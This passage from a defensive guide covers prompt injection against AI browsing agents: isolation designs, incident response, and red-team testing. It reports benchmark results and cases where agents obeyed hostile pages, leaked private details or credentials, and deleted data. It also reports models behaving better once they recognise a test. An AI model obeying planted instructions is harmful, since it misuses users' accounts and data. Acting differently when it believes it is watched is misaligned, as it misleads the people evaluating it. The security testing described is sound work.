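In other cases, SPIDES asks the user for approval. Without it, untrusted text cannot influence an action that uses her accounts or cause confidential data to reach an unauthorised site. This holds for any model, provided the labels are correct and the software works as designed.

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites that they built and labelled themselves, with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. In most attacks, once hostile instructions reached the main model, the test software replaced the model's next actions with the attacker's, so the results don't depend on the model resisting. No attack succeeded against SPIDES with any of five models. SOPGuard, which had stopped every leak between origins in its own tests, let through 53% to 73% of attacks, because MicroNet also includes attacks within one site and attacks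 that misuse accounts without moving data. In one attack, a direct message on a social network got the agent to copy the user's private recovery address into her public profile, and SOPGuard allowed this in all 25 runs.

With SPIDES, agents completed 67% to 86% of the harmless tasks, depending on the model. For three models, the completion rate was 5 to 11 percentage points lower than without protection. The two Claude Opus models did as well or better with SPIDES, partly because it hid credentials and phishing messages that had triggered their providers' safety filters. The estimated cost per task roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

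SPIDES averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task. A user who delegated 20 such tasks a day would answer about 37 requests. The tests assumed an ideal user who always distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones, so the 0% figure does not account for mistakes a tired user might make.

The labels are a greater practical obstacle, because website operators would have to add them and keep them accurate. Unlabelled content on a trusted site counts as trusted and public. If the user trusts a shop that has not labelled its reviews, a hostile review reaches the agent as trusted text. She can avoid this by leaving the shop off her list of trusted sites, but then she loses the protection for her account there. SPIDES also can't distinguish between two recipients on the same site, such as a colleague and a stranger who use the same mail service.

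### Why the result can still be wrong

Both designs protect the agent's actions better than its answers. In the earlier notation, the agent reads external content $X_e$, and the attacker controls part of it, $M_a$. Suppose the comparison table is

$$T=f(X_e),$$

where $f$ is the procedure that produces it. Compile-and-execute can fix $f$ in advance, but the attacker still supplies part of its input. Unless $f$ ignores $M_a$, the attacker can change $T$.

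In compile-and-execute, the third supplier's passage might make the quarantined model return a price of €90 instead of €190, which the program accepts because it is a valid number. Piet and colleagues give a similar example in which a classifier wrongly reports that a code change is valid and the program then approves it. In SPIDES, the quarantined model's answer can go straight to the user. A false table does not harm her accounts, but she may act on it.

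A carefully written program can limit the damage by giving each supplier's page to a separate call of the quarantined model and ranking the results with ordinary code. The third supplier could then falsify its own row but not remove a competitor's discount. The program could also check that the returned price appears on the supplier's page, which would catch the €90 unless the page showed that figure too. If the user asks for the "best" chair, however, a model has to compare the descriptions, and the passage can influence its judgement again.

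### The supplier example with these limits

The office assistant can get much of this protection without either research design. The table shows what the third supplier could still do under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the third supplier can still achieve |
|---|---|
| Logged-out browser on a disposable machine, no mailbox | Distort the whole table and learn what the user wrote in her request |
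| The same, with a separate reader for each supplier and ranking by code | Falsify its own price and delivery time |
| A new session with the mailbox, which receives only the user's choice and asks before sending | Win an order through the false figures |
| One session with the suppliers' pages and the mailbox, which asks before sending | Obtain the rival quotations if the user approves the wrong message |

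The second and third rows work well together because the user only has to check one price before ordering, which is easier than judging every request from an agent that can do everything at once.

### Detecting a compromise

The operator needs records of an agent's actions to tell whether it has been hijacked. The minimum log that OpenAI describes covers the person who started the task, the agent and task, the relevant context and policy, each tool action and its destination, approvals and refusals, and the results. The operator should store this log where the agent cannot change it.

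She can then look for steps with no clear connection to the request. For the chair comparison, these would include a mailbox search, a visit to an unrelated domain, a new memory entry or a new scheduled task. A series of blocked actions is also a warning, because the model may be following hostile instructions even though the limits are stopping it. Outcome manipulation may leave no such trace, so she also needs to compare a sample of the agent's answers with the original pages.

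To learn why an agent took the actions in its log, the operator also needs the page as the agent received it, since the site may have changed or may show investigators something else. A useful copy includes the server's full response with its headers, the text or screenshot that the software gave the model, the time, and every URL in any redirect chain. OpenAI advises collecting as little sensitive content as possible, because context can contain private data. One compromise is to keep full copies for a few weeks with restricted access, and longer only after an alarm.

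### Stopping the agent and repairing the damage

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. The operator should first stop the task along with any subagents and scheduled jobs, because revoking a token does not halt work already under way. Ending the task may leave a token valid at another service, so the operator should then revoke the tokens of every connected service. The operator should also end the browser's sessions on the websites themselves, since a copied session may work elsewhere even after the browser window is closed, and replace any password or key that the agent could read.

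Whoever responds to the compromise should save the evidence before deleting a disposable machine or clearing the agent's memory. The saved files may still contain the hostile instructions, so nobody should ask another agent with access to company systems to summarise them.

Next, the operator has to find out what changed. In the mailbox, she checks sent messages, forwarding rules and connected applications. In the shared folder, she checks edited files and new sharing links. She can restore an altered contract from an earlier version, but she cannot recall a quotation that has left the company. She also needs to tell the people whose information leaked or who received messages from the hijacked agent.

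Memory and configuration need the same care, because a single surviving instruction can restart the attack. Deleting only the suspicious entries is risky when the agent stores web text and user preferences together. Restoring a copy from before the visit or starting with an empty memory is safer. The operator should also restore or reset standing instructions, add-ons and scheduled tasks, which an attacker used to keep control of OpenClaw. The operator should then search the logs for other agents that read the same page.

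Before restarting the assistant, she should remove whatever permission made the damage possible and repeat the chair comparison without the third supplier's page. OpenAI recommends rehearsing this response before giving an agent broad autonomy, with drills that include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

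## Testing the agent before it is let onto the open web

A published attack success rate describes how a model behaves under its developer's test conditions. Operators also need to know how their own agent behaves with its software, accounts and tasks, which they can learn only by attacking the whole system before deployment. They should record how far each attack gets, because an agent can start to follow a hostile page's instructions but fail to achieve the attacker's goal.

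### Setting up the test

For the office assistant, the operator could work in five steps:

1. Choose tasks that users really give the assistant, such as the chair comparison, and run each one several times without an attack to see how often it succeeds.
2. List what an attacker might want from each task, in a form that a program can check afterwards. Examples are a rival quotation arriving at an outside address, a new forwarding rule in the mailbox, or a competitor's discount missing from the table.
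3. Copy the suppliers' pages and add hostile content only where an attacker could write it.
4. Give the assistant its usual software and permissions, but connect it to test accounts filled with invented data.
5. Run the task, record the outcome, restore everything to its starting state, and repeat.

The third step keeps the test realistic by limiting what the attacker controls. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), who built *WASP*, an early benchmark from Meta, objected that many tests gave the attacker too much control. For example, someone who controls a shop's checkout form doesn't need to hijack an agent to steal card numbers, because the form already collects them. Attackers in *WASP* could only open issues, write posts and leave comments on copies of the programming platform GitLab and the forum Reddit.

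The fourth step matters because an attack can start in one application and end in another. *MUZZLE*, published in February 2026, used a sandbox of linked websites that could be reset after every run. In two of five runs, text on a classified-ads site led the agent to delete a table from a separate database. A test limited to the classified-ads site would have missed this.

Copying websites takes work, and the copies go out of date. *IPI-proxy*, a tool released in May 2026, instead inserts hostile text into live pages on their way to the agent. It has 820 attack texts from six published collections, three ways of embedding them and six positions on the page, which makes 14,760 combinations. A small server records any visit the agent makes to the address named in an attack. The tool suits agents that are allowed to open only approved sites, since they never have to leave those sites. But the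 server can't detect a deleted file or a false price, and the agent's clicks still reach the real website, so the operator needs test accounts there too. The paper describing the tool reports no success rates.

When an attack fails, the operator should check that the hostile text reached the model. Otherwise, the operator may conclude that the model resisted text it never received. MUZZLE's software does this check automatically. It rewrites the text if the model received but ignored it, and tries another part of the page if the text was missing or cut off.

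### Three outcomes to record

For each run, the operator should record whether the agent started to obey the attacker, whether it achieved the attacker's goal, and whether it still did the user's task. Evtimov and colleagues used a language model to judge from the agent's reasoning and actions whether it had started to obey. For the other two, they used fixed rules that checked the result, such as whether a project still existed. Fixed rules are more reliable where they can be used, because a model can misjudge.

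A single figure would have been misleading for their 84 tests, because an agent using OpenAI's o1 model began to follow the attacker's instructions in 85.7% of them but achieved the attacker's goal in only 16.7%. The researchers called this "security through incompetence", a protection that disappears as agents improve. The agents they tried on ordinary tasks from an earlier benchmark completed only 2% to 21% of them, so they were often not capable enough to complete an attacker's task either.

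MUZZLE tested an agent using GPT-4o on eleven combinations of user task and attacker's goal, five times each. The agent started to follow the attacker's instructions in 43 of the 55 runs and completed the attack in 18. It never managed to install an eavesdropping connection in a code repository, which required filling in a long form, but it gave away login details in four runs out of five.

An attack can succeed even when the agent finishes the user's task. *WebTrap* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, May 2026) describes an attack that presents the attacker's goal as a necessary step in the user's task, then sends the agent back to its work. It uses up to three passages on different pages. In the longest web tasks, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 completed both the user's task and the attacker's goal in 47.6% of runs, compared with 17.5% for the best of the older attacks. In those runs, the user would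 have received the answer she asked for and had little reason to look further.

Recording all three outcomes also shows how much a defence interferes with the user's tasks. On the long GitLab tasks, a warning in the agent's standing instructions reduced the share of completed attacks from 66.7% to 29.2%, but the agent still started to obey the attacker 91.7% of the time. Filters that removed suspicious passages reduced completed attacks to 4.2%, but also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 75% to between 50% and 58%. In a version of the test with files instead of web pages, the filters stopped every attack, but the agent no longer completed any user tasks.

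*LoginTrap*, from August 2026, tested a simpler deception, a pop-up claiming that the visitor had to log in to continue. The researchers copied 80 real web pages and added a pop-up to each, written to suit the page but without using the user's task. Across 1,175 tasks and four models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, agents clicked the false login button 93% of the time on average and entered private details 86% of the time. Every task included invented private details that the agent could give away. The researchers controlled the whole page, so the result applies more to an imitation of a supplier's website than to a review posted on a real one.

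| Test | Model | Started to obey | Finished the attacker's goal | Still did the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evtimov and colleagues | o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| Evtimov and colleagues | GPT-4o, with screenshots | 42.9% | 3.6% | 69.0% |
| *MUZZLE* | GPT-4o | 78% | 33% | Not scored |
| Liu and colleagues, long GitLab tasks | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 95.8% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| *LoginTrap* | Average of four models | 93% | 86% | Not scored |

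The gap between starting and finishing is much smaller in the last two rows, but only partly because the agents are better. Liu and colleagues deliberately simplified the attacker's goals so that an agent would not appear safe just because it was incapable. Entering details in a login form is also easier than taking over a code repository.

All four studies focus on hijacking, so an operator has to add her own tests for outcome manipulation. This is easy when she builds the pages herself, because she knows the correct prices and can check the assistant's table against them.

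### Why fixed attack texts understate the risk

An attacker whose first page fails can change it and try again. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering*, from March 2026, describes each version of a phishing page that Guardio refined against Comet. The page imitated a pet shop's website and was designed to collect login details. Each time, Guardio asked Comet to log in and submit a refund form. After each refusal, another AI agent rewrote the page to remove whatever Comet had objected to.

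The first version of the page was deliberately crude, and Comet rejected it from a screenshot. The second looked more professional, but Comet still found it generic and suspicious. For the third, Comet also read the page's structure and objected to a security notice and the mixture of urgency and reassurance. Comet accepted the fourth version, entered the login details and reported that it had submitted the refund form. A test that used only the first version would have recorded an attack success rate of 0%.

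This was one scam against one browser, and the user's own request sent Comet to the fake shop. Guardio also sells protection against such scams. But the method needs no special access to the model, since an attacker can run a copy of the browser and watch its traffic. Guardio recommends that vendors stop exposing the reasons for a refusal. That would slow this method, although an attacker could still learn from whether each version worked.

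MUZZLE's software also revises its attacks, using records of what the agent read and did. GPT-4o completed the attacker's goal in 33% of MUZZLE runs, compared with 3.6% of runs with the fixed attack texts of Evtimov and colleagues. The two tests used different tasks and surrounding software, so revision may explain only part of the increase. Each MUZZLE run could also include several revised attacks, so the 33% is the share of searches that found a working attack, not the share of page reads that led to a compromise.

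Even a fixed text works better when its writer knows the user's task. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a defensive prompt started to obey 50% of the texts that mentioned its task and 32% of those that did not. An attacker can often guess the task from the page. For example, most assistants that open a chair supplier's price list are probably comparing chairs.

Models may also behave better in a test because they recognise it as one. *WARP*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, examined 4,608 runs by six leading models on four published benchmarks. When asked, the models identified more than half of the runs on each benchmark as evaluations. Adding an explicit sign of a test to one benchmark, *DoomArena*, lowered the attack success rate by 10.9 percentage points, while adding unrelated text of the same length did not lower it. The operator should therefore use plausible names, addresses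 and documents in the test, and avoid well-known attack phrases that may be in the model's training data.

Fixed attack texts are still useful for checking that an update hasn't made the agent worse, because they are easy to rerun. Before giving the agent access to anything valuable, the operator should also give testers everything an outsider could learn about the agent and have them revise their attacks for a set number of hours. The operator should then fix what they find and test again with new attacks, since the fixes may have stopped only the old ones.

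### What the developers' figures count

Some developers publish results from tests against attackers who adapt. The figures below come from Anthropic, The Decoder and VentureBeat, and all concern Anthropic's Claude models. Gray Swan is a security company that runs its own tests.

| Test | Model | What the rate counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's browser test, 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Share of the attacks the agent encountered, with 100 attempts per environment | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
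| Anthropic's browser test, 2026 | Opus 5 | Successful attacks across 129 scenarios | 0% |
| Gray Swan's general injection test | Opus 5 | A success within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Gray Swan's "very strong" attacks | Opus 4.5 | A success within 1, 10 or 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63% |
| Test on a graphical interface | Opus 4.6, without safeguards | A success within 1 or 200 attempts | 17.8%, 78.6% |

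These figures can't be compared directly. The 1.4% for Opus 4.5 is the share of attacks that succeed, while its 63% is the chance that at least one of 100 attacks succeeds. If an attacker makes 100 attempts in each environment and 1.4% succeed overall, the successes might all fall in a few environments, which would suggest a problem with particular pages. Or every environment might have at least one, in which case an attacker who kept trying could succeed in any of them.

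The setting in which an agent is tested affects the result as much as how attempts are counted. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards. On a graphical interface, 200 attempts produced at least one success 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards. A company that chose the model for its coding result would badly underestimate the risk of using it to operate a desktop.

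The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every published injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Goel reports in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that they matched recent models on most alignment measures, but gives no result for prompt injection.

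OpenAI's account of its automated attacker and Google's article on Chrome's browsing agent describe defences but don't give attack success rates, so neither is in this table. Gray Swan tested several companies' models with the same attacks in 2025, and The Decoder reported attack success rates as high as 92% for rivals of Opus 4.5, such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. That comparison is fairer than one between separate company reports, but newer models have replaced all those tested. An operator choosing between current products should either run the same test on all of them or ask each vendor how many attempts the attacker had, whether the safeguards were on, and what counted as success.

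A low attack success rate can still be too high. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described a 1% success rate against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk.

### How many runs are enough

If each hostile page has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, as calculated earlier. An agent that meets three hostile pages a year would take decades to reach 100 attempts, but an attacker who targets one company could make them in an afternoon.

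The rule of $3/n$ applies to attack runs as well as to page counts, so a test with no successful attacks only puts an upper limit on the success rate. The rule comes from solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$, where $p$ is the highest success rate that would still produce such a test 5% of the time. After 300 runs with no success, the operator can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A single success in 300 runs would raise that limit to about 1.6%. For the 129 scenarios in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5, the limit is 2.3%, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the model will encounter.

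In practice, attempts are not independent. Gray Swan's strong attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on the first attempt. Independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once in 38% of cases after ten tries and in 99% after a hundred. The actual figures were 33.6% and 63%. The reason is that some cases are much harder than others. If case $i$ has its own success rate $p_i$, the average chance of at least one success is

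$$1-\mathbb{E}\left[(1-p_i)^n\right]\le 1-(1-\bar p)^n,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average rate. In an extreme example, an attack always works in one case out of a hundred and never in the others. The average rate is 1%, and it remains 1% however often the attacker repeats the attempt.

Attackers can learn from failed attempts, so a series of failures doesn't show that the next attempt will fail too. Guardio's first three pages failed and the fourth worked. Copies of the same agent also tend to fail together, so a company with 1,000 copies of one assistant should prepare for a page that hijacks most of them at once, even if it expects only ten to fail based on its tests.

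The operator should spread her runs over many tasks, pages and attacks. Running one page 300 times measures the agent's behavior on that page only. If she runs 30 pages ten times each and each page gives the same result every time, she effectively has 30 tests. Even if no attack succeeds, she can rule out only success rates above about 10%. Some repetition is still necessary because agents vary from run to run. LoginTrap made up to nine attempts on each page, and with the Browser Use agent all 80 pages succeeded at least once with every model.

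### From test results to permissions

Test results should determine what the agent may do without asking. Operators can base the upper limits on those of Anthropic's Duet, an agent that works while its user is away. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), Duet may never move money between bank accounts, even with approval. It needs approval for every payment, and a check outside the model compares each action with what the user wanted. The operator should test such approvals twice, once with a simulated user who refuses every suspicious request and once with one who approves everything. The difference between the two results shows how much of the agent's safety depends on the user's attention.

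The thresholds below are a matter of judgement, and a company with more to lose should set stricter ones. The operator needs to repeat the test whenever the model, the surrounding software or the permissions change. Fable 5.2 appeared seven weeks after Opus 5.5, so the results of an annual test would soon be out of date.

| What the test found | What the agent may hold |
|---|---|
| No test yet, or the hostile text seldom reached the model | A logged-out browser on a disposable machine, with no private data |
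| The agent finished an attacker's goal in any run | The same, until the operator removes the access that the attack used and repeats the test |
| The agent started to obey but failed through its own mistakes | The same, because a more capable model might finish |
| The agent started to obey, but a fixed rule outside the model stopped it every time | Only the access that the rule protects |
| No success in 300 varied runs with fixed texts | Accounts with little private data, where the user can undo any change |
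| No success in 300 varied runs against testers who revised their attacks | The mailbox and shared folder, with approval for every outgoing message and new sharing link |
| A hostile page changed the agent's answer in any run | No authority to order anything until a person has checked the figures |
| Any result, however good | No bank transfers, and no payments or permanent deletions without approval |
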